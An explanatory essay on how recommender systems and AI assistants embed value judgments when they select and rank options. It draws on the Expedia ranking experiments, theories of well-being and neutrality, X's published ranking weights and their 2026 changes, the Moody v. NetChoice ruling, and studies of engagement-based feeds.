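# Value judgments in how recommender systems and AI assistants select options

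## What is curation, and when does it express a judgment of value?

Curation is selecting, ordering or suggesting options for someone. Librarians, newspaper editors and friends who recommend restaurants all do it. Recommender systems do it when they pick and order items for each user from a large stock of posts, films or products, and AI assistants do something similar when they answer a request for ideas with a short list. The recipient sees a small part of what exists. The philosophical question is whether anyone can pick that part for another person without some view of what is good for them.

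A person who has just moved to a city and has most evenings free opens an app and asks how to spend them. The city offers 200 activities, such as a choir, a boxing gym, a pub quiz, a film club, a night class in Portuguese and a volunteer shift at a food bank, but the app can show only five. The *available set* is the 200 activities the newcomer could in principle do, and the *presented set* is the five the app shows. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) relies on a definition that makes the same distinction, describing recommender systems as algorithms that start from a large stock of items and determine which ones each person sees. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five activities from 200, ignoring order, so the app needs some rule, even if that rule is to choose at random.

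Filtering removes options, such as activities that have sold out or cost more than the newcomer can spend. Ranking puts the remaining options in order without removing any. Suggesting presents a few options as worth considering. Large platforms combine several such steps, usually with a formula that scores each item. Ranking can have the same effect as filtering when the app presents only some of the options. A newcomer who can scroll through all 200 activities can easily reach the sixth, but one who hears only the top five won't hear about it. A newcomer who knows that the app dropped everything over a certain price can also look for the expensive options elsewhere, whereas one who gets five suggestions without explanation can't tell what the other 195 were or why the app left them out.

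### Open, but hardly ever taken

An option can be open to people even when there is almost no chance that any of them will choose it. If an app shows a newcomer five activities and leaves out the Portuguese class, the class still has places and the newcomer is still free to join it. But an option's position in a list measurably affects how likely people are to choose it.

Some of the best evidence on how position affects choice comes from the travel site Expedia, which put hotels in random order for about 30% of the searches in a large dataset from 2012 and 2013. In an ordinary list, the hotels near the top are usually there for a reason, so nobody can tell whether people click because of the hotel or because of its position. Random order separates the two effects. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analysed 51,510 of these random lists, with about 26 hotels in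 each. An average hotel got a click 4.39% of the time and a booking 0.27% of the time. (The dataset includes only searches with at least one click, so the rates among all visitors were presumably lower.) Each step up the list added 0.14 percentage points to a hotel's chance of a click. Moving a hotel thirteen places, from the middle of the list to the top, therefore added 1.82 points, or about 40% of the average click rate, and raised its chance of a booking by about 38% of the average, with no change to the hotel itself.

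Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, had already used the same experiment to study how position affects choice. A hotel's position in the list affected whether people looked at it, but once they had opened its page, position no longer affected whether they booked. People might take a high position as a sign of quality, so Ursu tested for this using cases where Expedia had inserted an advertisement for an unnamed, discounted hotel. The advertisement pushed the hotels beneath it down the list for reasons unrelated to the hotels themselves, and they got fewer clicks. Ursu concluded that a low position makes an option more trouble to look at but does not change people's opinion of it.

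That is less reassuring than it may sound, since people can only weigh up what they have seen. Greminger also found that cheaper hotels, and hotels that people tend to like anyway, gained the most from moving up the list. So a low position does the most harm to options that people would otherwise have chosen. Someone booking a hotel room usually has a clear purpose, while a newcomer with an open question about how to spend an evening has less to go on. Position may well matter more to the newcomer, though an experiment on hotels can't show whether it does.

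### What the word "recommend" suggests

Resnick and Varian proposed the name "recommender system" in *Recommender Systems* (1997) for programs previously known mostly as "collaborative filtering". The older phrase came from the developers of Tapestry, an early 1990s system in which people recorded their reactions to documents so that others could use those reactions as a filter. Resnick and Varian preferred the new name because the people who supply recommendations may not knowingly collaborate with those who receive them, and because a system may point out especially interesting items as well as filter out the rest.

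In their description, people make the recommendations, and the software aggregates them and directs them to suitable recipients. The word "recommend" fits that arrangement well, because a person had read each item and formed an opinion of it. It fits less well when a feed infers interest from how long someone paused on a video, since nobody involved need have thought the video was good. Alexandru Mateescu, a doctoral student in philosophy, argues in *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026), a note for 4TU.Ethics, that the label made the technology look like friendly advice and drew attention away from its influence, and that "preference shapers" would have done the opposite. The label probably wasn't the only cause. Still, a friend who recommends a restaurant normally thinks it is worth going to, and the term implies a similar judgment when applied to software.

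Engineers have to replace the suggestion with something a computer can calculate. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, report that practitioners often sum up the task as finding good items, and object that this is too broad to work with. A designer must also specify the set of options, what counts as a good recommendation, and how to evaluate the results. For an online shop, a good recommendation may be one that leads to a purchase. For news, it may be a relevant story, with click rate as a proxy for relevance. Jannach, Resnick and colleagues (2016) call the field's usual formulation of its problem "well-defined but narrow". Whether counting purchases amounts to judging what is good for customers depends on what it takes for a selection to contain a judgment.

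### Held, presupposed and as-if judgments

Curation most plainly expresses a value judgment when somebody holds that judgment. Suppose an editor at an app company puts a choir at the top of a newcomer's recommendations because the editor thinks singing with others is good for lonely people. That judgment explains the choice, and the newcomer could ask the editor about it. The judgments may also come from people outside the company. If 400 residents give the choir five stars and the app averages their ratings, the opinions are the residents', although someone at the company decided to average them.

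Now suppose that nobody at the company has any opinion about choirs. The app shows the five activities with the highest attendance last year because an engineer found attendance easy to sort by. That explains the list but gives the newcomer no reason to follow it. To justify the list to the newcomer, the company would have to claim something like "what many people attend is probably worth one of your evenings". In such a case the rule *presupposes* a judgment of value, because no adequate defence of it can do without one. Whether a defence is adequate depends partly on its audience. If a list is ordered by commission, the company can defend it to shareholders without mentioning the newcomer's good. But the newcomer asked for help with their evenings, and giving them the same defence would amount to admitting that the list was ordered for the company's benefit.

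There is also a sense that needs neither a believer nor a defence, only effects. A selection can work out *as if* somebody held a certain judgment. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, show how to calculate such judgments for public programmes that rank households for help. They first estimate how much each household gains from the programme, and then look for the values under which the ranking would make sense. Leaving out a term for error, they write the worth of helping household *i* as

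ΔSᵢ = μᵢ × (Δvᵢ₀ + λ₁Δvᵢ₁ + λ₂Δvᵢ₂ + C)

Here Δvᵢ₀ is the household's gain in consumption, and the other two Δv terms are its gains in, for example, health and schooling. Each λ is the value of one of those outcomes relative to consumption, μᵢ is the weight on the household itself, and C is any value the programme has apart from its measured effects. The test case was PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. Its ranking of households is consistent with a weight on Indigenous households 11.7% lower than on others, even though Indigenous households were more likely to receive benefits, because they gained so much more from the programme. This can be true even if the officials who designed the programme never had such a weight in mind.

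The same arithmetic works for the app. Suppose the pub quiz would give the newcomer 4 units of enjoyment and 3 of company, while the film club would give them 6 of enjoyment and no company. If the app puts the quiz first, then 4 + 3λ must exceed 6, so the implied exchange rate λ is greater than 2/3. The app behaves as though a unit of company were worth more than two thirds of a unit of enjoyment. If it puts the film club first, λ must be less than 2/3.

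The values that a selection implies depend on which outcomes the analyst counts. Including the price of a ticket, or an early start the next morning, would change the bounds on those values. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats omitted outcomes as having no value, and that the values it recovers may differ from the ones policymakers actually hold. As-if judgments are also easy to find. Even a randomly drawn list will often fit some set of weights, so finding an as-if judgment is not enough to fault whoever made the list.

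Much of the talk about values in technology does not distinguish these senses. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds as "inherently value-laden", with values "passively encoded as a byproduct of engagement optimization". Engagement here means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes and viewing time. The claim is most naturally read as one about as-if judgments, and it can be true even if no engineer at the company holds those values.

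A list that serves people well is also weak evidence that anyone was trying to serve them. Greminger used the Expedia data to build rankings for three different objectives (the site's revenue, the number of bookings and customer welfare). In simulations, each ranking did better than both random order and Expedia's own order on all three measures, including the ones it wasn't built to improve.

### Theories of what is good for a person

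Anyone who judges that the choir would be better for the newcomer than the boxing gym relies, knowingly or not, on some account of what makes things good for people. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes what is good for a person from what has aesthetic or moral value. A concert can be superb and do nothing for someone who needed a quiet night, and a shift at the food bank may be admirable whether or not it is good for the volunteer.

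The philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the usual division of theories of well-being in 1984, sorting them into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. (*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division standard but argues against it.) For a hedonist, the balance of pleasure over pain is what counts. On a desire theory, also called a *preference-satisfaction* theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The choir is then good for the newcomer if they want to sing in it, and the dignity of choral music is irrelevant. More refined versions are based on what people would want if they had all the relevant facts.

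On an *objective-list* theory, some things, commonly including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. The Portuguese class therefore has some value for the newcomer even if they would rather stay on the sofa. Critics find this view elitist. Some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, on which knowledge benefits people only when they also enjoy it or want it.

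*Perfectionism* has many meanings. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) distinguishes a broad sense, which covers any theory with a list of objective goods such as knowledge, moral virtue and difficult achievements, from a narrower one that grounds those goods in human nature. In politics, perfectionists add that institutions may promote the better ways of living. This political claim is the one that matters for an app, and it doesn't follow from accepting a list of objective goods. *Well-Being* points out that someone can hold a highly élitist view of what makes a life go well and still forbid all paternalistic interference. A perfectionist also doesn't have to want everyone to see the same five activities. *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how a perfectionist can accept many different good lives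 that can't be ranked against one another.

A second way to divide theories is by how much they commit their holders to. A *thin* theory of the good, an idea from John Rawls, covers only things that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, income and information. Someone with only a thin theory can say that the app should state prices and closing times correctly, since nearly everyone needs to know them. A *substantive* theory ranks ends, activities or ways of life, so someone who holds one may have a view on whether choirs are better than boxing. Writers on well-being also use "substantive" more loosely, for any account of what well-being consists in. Preference theories fit the division awkwardly because they are accounts of what makes a life go well, but they rank activities only by what people want.

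### Neutral in what respect?

Many people would prefer the app to be neutral between different views of the good. Political philosophers developed the vocabulary for this kind of neutrality to discuss states. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* starts from a simple scheme in which a state adopts a policy with certain intentions and can expect the policy to have certain effects. Neutrality can apply to the intentions, the policy itself or its effects.

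A curator is neutral in *aim* if they don't set out to make some way of life more or less successful. They are neutral in *procedure* if their basic reason for adopting a rule involves no judgment about the worth of a way of life. (Patten calls this neutrality of justification.) A curator can be neutral in procedure but not in aim. Suppose the city pays the app to promote team sports in order to reduce the city's health spending. The app isn't neutral in aim, because it is trying to get people to play. But it is neutral in procedure, because the reason for the rule is to save money, not a judgment that a sporting life is better. Neutrality of *effect* requires that, compared with some baseline, the rule either leaves no way of life more successful than its rivals or compensates the rivals for the difference.

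Patten thinks almost nothing meets this last requirement, since even ordinary liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive. In one of Patten's examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never get a game, even though both groups have the same rights. Patten regards such a policy as neutral in another sense, neutrality of *treatment*, because it accommodates both groups equally. An app that gave every club the same number of appearances would also treat them equally in this sense, but the film club could run with six people and the cricket club couldn't.

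These kinds of neutrality overlap with the kinds of value judgment but do not correspond to them exactly. A rule that presupposes a judgment about better and worse ways to live will normally fail neutrality of procedure. An engineer who thinks theatre far superior to bowling can still satisfy neutrality of aim by writing a rule that ignores that opinion. Neutrality of effect is less similar to an as-if judgment than it looks, because it concerns which ways of life prosper, whereas an as-if judgment is a set of weights that a selection happens to fit.

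Patten's argument for neutrality is also about governments. Fairness gives them a reason to be neutral that does not apply to individuals in the same way. A friend who suggests the boxing gym because she thinks boxing is good for people wrongs nobody. An app is neither a friend nor a government, so it is easier to apply the definitions to it than the duty to be neutral.

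## Where do judgments of value enter a recommender system?

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the typical recommender system on a large platform as a pipeline with four stages. Moderation removes items that the platform doesn't allow. Candidate generation narrows the rest to about 500 items that might interest a particular user. Ranking scores and sorts these, and re-ranking adjusts the order so that the items work together as a list. Companies keep many of the details private, so Thorburn and colleagues pieced this description together from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Real systems sometimes merge neighbouring stages or moderate at more than one point.

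Every stage of a recommender system involves a choice about what is worth showing. Platforms do nearly all of the selecting before they apply the ranking formula, which gets most of the public attention.

### What never gets a score

Platforms can moderate some content without judging what is good for users. In many countries, a company is liable for hosting defamation or child sexual abuse material, so it can remove both simply to obey the law. Platforms also remove content under their own policies, such as those on nudity or public health misinformation, because someone has decided that the content is harmful.

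Automated filters make mistakes even when everyone accepts the rule they enforce, so someone must decide which mistakes matter more. X (formerly Twitter) handles this with two sets of rules, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code X published in August 2026. If a user follows the author of a post, X skips 26 checks that it applies to posts from strangers. X tunes some of its spam filters to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch posts that aren't spam. It tolerates those errors for strangers' posts but not for posts from accounts the user follows, which implies that it considers wrongly hiding a post the user asked for to be the worse mistake.

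However, moderation alone can't fill a feed. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, suggest that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids "bad" without also defining "good". A ban on false news doesn't help an editor choose among the true stories. An app for someone new to a city could remove every scam and dangerous event and still have to choose five activities from the remaining 190.

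Candidate generation removes most items. On a platform with a million items, a cut to 500 removes 99.95% of them before the ranking formula scores anything. A platform can have billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so this step usually has to use little computation and can't analyze each item in depth.

Platforms choose which items to rank in roughly two ways. Some take recent posts from the accounts a user follows and add highly ranked posts from earlier sessions that the user hasn't seen yet. This treats following someone as reason enough to consider their posts. Others run a smaller, faster version of the ranking model over the whole stock. Engineers often train this smaller model to imitate the full one, in which case it reproduces the full model's value judgments and adds errors of its own. It presumably does worst with items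 whose appeal is hard to detect.

A post that isn't a candidate has no score, so changing the ranking formula can't help it. The platform is also unlikely to notice what it has missed, because its models learn from what people did with items they saw, and no such records exist for a post that nobody saw. X's code partly corrects this, but only for posts that have already become candidates. It can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed of 35. Deciding how much of people's attention to use for finding out whether unknown posts are any good is also a value judgment.

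Some options never enter the stock. Suppose the newcomer's app takes its 200 activities from ticketing websites. Its list then leaves out a choir that advertises on a noticeboard in a church hall, and a walk by the river with a neighbour. The app works as if activities without tickets were worse, even if nobody at the company thinks so. If the company advertises the list as the best the city has to offer, it assumes without checking that little of value happens outside the ticketing sites.

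### The value model

At the ranking stage the platform gives each candidate a number that is meant to capture the value of showing it to this user now. Thorburn and colleagues call the formula behind the number a *value model*, a name that some platforms use themselves. In most large systems it is mainly a weighted sum. Machine-learning models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely the user is to like a post, comment on it or share it. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified example, which Brown reproduces:

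Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected dwell time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user looks at the item. The three negative terms are "integrity signals", which concern the item itself rather than what the user will do with it.

Suppose a platform has to order two posts. Post A is an angry claim about parking charges, which many people will want to answer. Post B is photographs of the city's allotments, which people are more likely to enjoy without replying. Neither post comes from a fake account or contains low-quality news, so the terms for those are zero.

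| Term | Weight | A: prediction | A: points | B: prediction | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **2.25** | | **1.98** |

Post A, about parking, ranks first. If the company cuts the weight on comments from 3 to 1, post A's score falls to 1.85 and post B's to 1.94, so post B, about allotments, ranks first even though the predictions haven't changed. The order changes when the comment weight passes 1.5. The company can use better models to check whether 20% of users like this one really would comment on post A, but it still has to decide how much a comment is worth compared with a like.

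The weight given to a comment doesn't show who benefits from it. According to Thorburn and colleagues, the score combines value to the user, the content provider, the platform and society. Two companies could both set the weight at 3, and produce identical feeds, for different reasons. One might believe people get something out of the posts they comment on, while the other might choose it because people who comment come back the next day and see more advertisements.

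Platforms set their weights in different ways. YouTube favours watch time, while TikTok favours time in the app and whether users return. Google and LinkedIn have used algorithms to find the weights that best serve a single overriding goal, such as keeping users. People still choose that goal, even though the algorithm works out how many likes a comment is worth.

Instagram has adjusted its weights when its interface changed. If a designer makes the like button bigger, people press it more readily, so a like becomes weaker evidence that they value the post. An engineer may then reduce the weight on likes without changing their view of what matters. A single weight therefore reflects both how reliably an action signals something and how much that thing matters.

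Scoring posts one at a time can also fill the top of a feed with a single story or author, which is the usual reason for re-ranking. Instagram has penalised successive posts from the same account in its Explore view. X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, so that post needs 1.6 times the score of another author's first post to tie with it. The designers of such rules have judged that variety is usually better than repetition. Thorburn and colleagues mention exceptions, such as breaking news or a listener who has asked for one genre of music. The last adjustments may not be for the user. For example, X's default advertising software can reorder posts after ranking so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

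### X changes a weight

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms often change their weights, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published a new system built on technology from the Grok language model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks.

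X's most recent published weights date from 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, as saying that people outside the company can run parts of the system themselves. But they can't confirm that it is the system X actually uses, as several Slashdot commenters pointed out.

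The August formula combines about sixty predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link to the post 20 and a report to the moderators −234. According to a marketing guide from PostEverywhere (2026), the weights in April 2023 were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. The two sets of weights are hard to compare because each weight multiplies a prediction, and X has replaced the models that make the predictions. The lower weight for replies therefore does not by itself show that X now cares less about them.

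The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore a misreading. If the chance of a report rises by 0.1 percentage points, the score falls by 0.234, and the chance of a like would have to rise by almost 47 percentage points to make up for it.

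The weight on reports is so large partly because reports are so rare. X's engineers explain in the code that the weights take account of how common each action is, since a rare action would otherwise hardly affect the score. This adjustment also involves a value judgment. The engineers could have left the weight so small that reports almost never affected a post's ranking, but they scaled it up because they thought reports should affect it.

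X made such a decision on 13 July 2026, when it began to favour posts from people whom a user follows and who follow the user back (Hutchinson, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, 2026). Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the system had lacked information about which follows were mutual. According to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026), Bier thought this gap had made replies feel like a "battleground" full of strangers.

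A month later Bier, who had since left the job, gave a blunter account in response to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), and that X knew angry replies led people to see more ragebait. So X gave the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The two announcements apparently describe the same change.

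The published code contains a smaller boost than Bier's phrase suggests. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, quadrupling it, but only for original posts between people who follow each other. If a user has a 10% chance of replying to either of two posts, a stranger's post gains 0.5 points from that prediction and a friend's gains 2. X's code works like the invented example, except that the weight differs between two posts rather than between two dates. X judged that a conversation with a friend was worth more than one with a stranger, and Bier publicly explained why.

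In the study that prompted Bier's reply, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in the posts with those the users said they held. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence, and people often replied to posts they disagreed with. The study was observational and took place almost two years before the July change, so it can't confirm that the change worked.

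The August weights may already be out of date. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that in October Musk described work on predicting how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end, but that X didn't explain how much weight these predictions would get relative to the existing ones.

### Does a prediction endorse anything?

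An engineer might say that ranking a feed involves no value judgment, just as forecasting rain doesn't mean recommending it. On this view, the system estimates what each user will do and sorts posts by those estimates, and nobody has claimed that any of the posts is good.

This is right about individual posts. No one at X has to have read the post about parking charges, let alone approved of it, and an estimate that 20% of similar users would comment is either correct or incorrect.

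Predictions alone don't determine the order of posts. X uses the same model and the same kind of data to predict whether a user will like a post and whether they will report it. A high chance of a like moves the post up, and a high chance of a report moves it down, because people at X chose a positive weight for likes and a negative weight for reports.

Judgments of value can enter a recommender system when it combines its predictions into a score, even if it learns to make those predictions from data. X said in its notes on the May 2026 version that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", according to helloai in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. Features are the inputs from which a model makes its predictions. X still had to combine the predictions into a score, and the May version did so with a weighted sum.

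The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that political biases once visible in the source code now lie in the trained model. If so, they are harder for outsiders to find, because a file of weights won't reveal them. But this doesn't help the engineer's case, since somebody gave the model the task of picking out posts that attract likes and replies.

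The objection is more plausible for a simpler system, such as a feed that predicts only the chance of a click and puts the likeliest post first. That feed has no weights to argue about. But "show the likeliest first" is still a rule, not a prediction, and the same probabilities could equally be used to build a feed of things the user would never have clicked on unprompted. The newcomer's app might predict a 95% chance that they will go to the pub quiz on Thursday, because they have gone every Thursday since they arrived. Suggesting the quiz would be useless, however good the prediction.

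The rule relies on a value judgment, much as sorting activities by attendance did. To justify the ranking to users, the company would probably have to say that people tend to click on what is worth their attention. Whether that is true depends on how strongly engagement indicates what people want.

A feed can also favour certain values without anyone having intended it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from people's feeds, and gave more weight to posts nearer the top. Feeds ranked by engagement favoured individualistic values. When participants set their own weights on values, the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement order. By itself, this shows only that the ranking works as if someone had judged some values more important than others, which is a poor basis for blaming anyone.

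I think that changes once a company in X's position knows about the effect. By Bier's account, X knew that the reply prediction was spreading ragebait before it changed the weight. Even if a company that discovers such an effect and leaves the weight alone never set out to promote anger, it can no longer say that nobody has considered the effect, because it has decided, at least for now, that the effect is acceptable.

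### What a court asks

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether arranging other people's posts can be a form of expression. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged them. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, treated feeds such as Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage as expressive. She reasoned that a platform that uses its own standards to include, exclude or demote posts creates a new compilation, much as a newspaper editor does, even if it lets most posts through. The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional, because the lower courts hadn't considered the laws' full range of applications.

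The majority expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no independent standards about content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, suggested in a concurrence that the First Amendment might apply differently if an algorithm automatically shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. She also questioned whether a human being with constitutional rights has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what counts as hateful.

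This resembles the engineer's objection, but the Court had a narrower question. The First Amendment protects speakers from the government, so a court has to find a speaker and a choice that belongs to them. That choice can express a view without involving any judgment about what is good for the audience. For example, a newspaper owner who fills the front page with attacks on a business rival is expressing a view, and the law protects it whether or not readers benefit.

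A court might rule that the feed that sorts by clicks expresses nothing, but sorting by clicks would still presuppose a claim about what is worth users' time. In Barrett's AI tool, a philosopher can find one judgment in the instruction to remove hateful content and another in the standard the tool ends up applying, but for a court, it also matters whether either judgment belongs to a person.

Platforms also have reason to stress their editorial judgment when fighting regulation and their users' behaviour when answering complaints about ragebait. The design of the system is better evidence than either description. Thorburn and colleagues write that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, so most large feeds are closer to the ones Kagan described than to Barrett's hypothetical.

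Some choices in those feeds don't set standards about content, however. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75, whatever the posts contain. A court might well find nothing expressive in that rule, but it still means a post from one of those accounts needs an initial score a third higher to rank equally with a post from an account the user follows.

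## Does giving people what they want avoid judging what is good for them?

A company accused of building its own values into a feed can reply that the values belong to its users. On this defence, the software estimates what each person wants and supplies it. If the software counts a comment three times as much as a like, the company can say that comments are better evidence of what people want, so nobody there needs to judge how users should spend their time.

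Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a version of this answer to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026. A 20-year-old Californian had sued Meta and YouTube, alleging that a social media addiction that began in childhood had led to depression and anxiety. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg argued "people will want to use it more" because Instagram is valuable. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal projections that daily Instagram use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that he described time spent as a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable.

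The jury found both companies liable and awarded $6 million, and both have appealed, according to 710 WOR's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts dispute the idea of addiction behind the verdict. But Zuckerberg's inference could be wrong even if nobody is addicted to Instagram, because people spend time on many things they don't much value.

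Researchers make the same defence in more general terms. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) says the dominant story in the field is that recommender systems estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items. The paper points out that this story justifies recommenders by their consequences for people's welfare, measured by how well their preferences are satisfied. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) likewise finds the usual approach close to revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose.

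The defence has three premises:

1. What people do on a platform shows what they prefer.
2. It is good for people to get what they prefer.
3. The platform finds these preferences and does not create them.

If all three premises were true, a company could say that it only delivers what people want. It would still hold one view about what is good for people, the second premise, which hedonists and objective-list theorists reject. At most, then, the defence could show that the company needs no opinion about particular options such as choirs and boxing gyms. Khosrowi and Beck think it doesn't show even that. They call the justification defective because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and they doubt that recommenders work with genuine information about the preferences that matter to welfare.

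### What a watched video leaves open

Brown imagines someone who scrolls past one video and then stops at another for twelve seconds. A system that learns from viewing time will probably show this person more videos like the second. Brown gives six possible descriptions of what happened, and they call for different responses.

| What happened | What the person would want next |
|---|---|
| They enjoy videos like y | More like y |
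| Y caught their eye, and they don't mind which kind they get | Either kind |
| Y caught their eye, but they think such videos a waste of time and would rather have the other kind | More like x |
| Y caught their eye, but they think both kinds a waste of time | Something else |
| Their spouse was talking to them, and they weren't watching | No change |
| They hated y and watched it anyway | Nothing like y |

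The platform records the same viewing time in all six cases. More data would help with some of them. A spouse won't interrupt every cookery video, for example, so the effect of the interruptions averages out over hundreds of viewings. But someone who keeps stopping at videos that irritate them produces the same record as someone who keeps stopping at videos they love, and another year of viewing times wouldn't distinguish the two. X had this problem with angry replies.

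Brown takes the underlying point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that actions alone can't establish preferences. You can't tell from watching a smoker light a cigarette whether they are enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another packet. Sen thought economists would need other sources of information, including "introspection and discussion".

A want can also be real but temporary. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is having tests. The friend's results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. The record may also combine the behavior of several people. Milano and colleagues note that a family can share a Netflix account, which the software treats as one user.

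Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to think these errors don't cancel out. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and more alike from one person to the next, so they are easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour accurately will therefore learn people's reactions better than their judgments. Lerman proposes this mechanism but does not measure the size of the bias.

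Some economists avoid this difficulty by defining a preference as nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices, so that preferring the pub quiz to the film club just means picking the quiz when both are available. The first premise then can't be false, but the second becomes hard to believe. If hate-watching a video counts as preferring it, it is unclear why more of it would do the viewer any good. The defence works only if clicks can reveal preferences and those preferences are worth satisfying, and it is not obvious that any one definition of preference meets both conditions.

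### Asking people instead

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected for people with what those people said they wanted to see. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and answered questions about every one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

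The engagement ranking picked angrier tweets than the newest-first list did. Readers rated the authors' anger 0.47 standard deviations higher, and the tweets' hostility towards the other political side 0.24 higher. The readers themselves felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier, but also slightly happier.

The results on what people wanted are more mixed than summaries of the study tend to suggest. Overall, participants wanted the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly more than those in the newest-first list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. A company looking at time spent would therefore have considered the ranking a success, even though people's answers showed almost no benefit overall and a loss on politics.

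The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single point in time. Their answers can also hardly be called reflective, because they answered yes, no or indifferent to about twenty tweets in a row and considered each one only briefly.

An older experiment came closer to capturing people's considered wishes by letting them set limits on their smartphone use that they couldn't easily override (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2022, as reported by Brown). Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% of participants set limits that actually constrained them, and they were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, which implies that participants would otherwise have spent nearly two hours and twenty minutes a day on their phones. Most people wanted to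 use their phones less than they did, but they didn't want to stop. Time spent is therefore a biased measure of what people want, but it still gives a platform some information.

### Is it good for people to get what they want?

Even with a perfect record of everyone's preferences, a platform would still rely on the premise that satisfying them is good for people. A newcomer may want to join a Portuguese class because they wrongly believe it is free. They may also sign up for a shift at the food bank purely for the sake of the people who eat there. They then get exactly what they prefer, but may end up tired, cold and no better off. Counting every completed shift as a gain for the volunteer confuses what someone wants with what is good for them.

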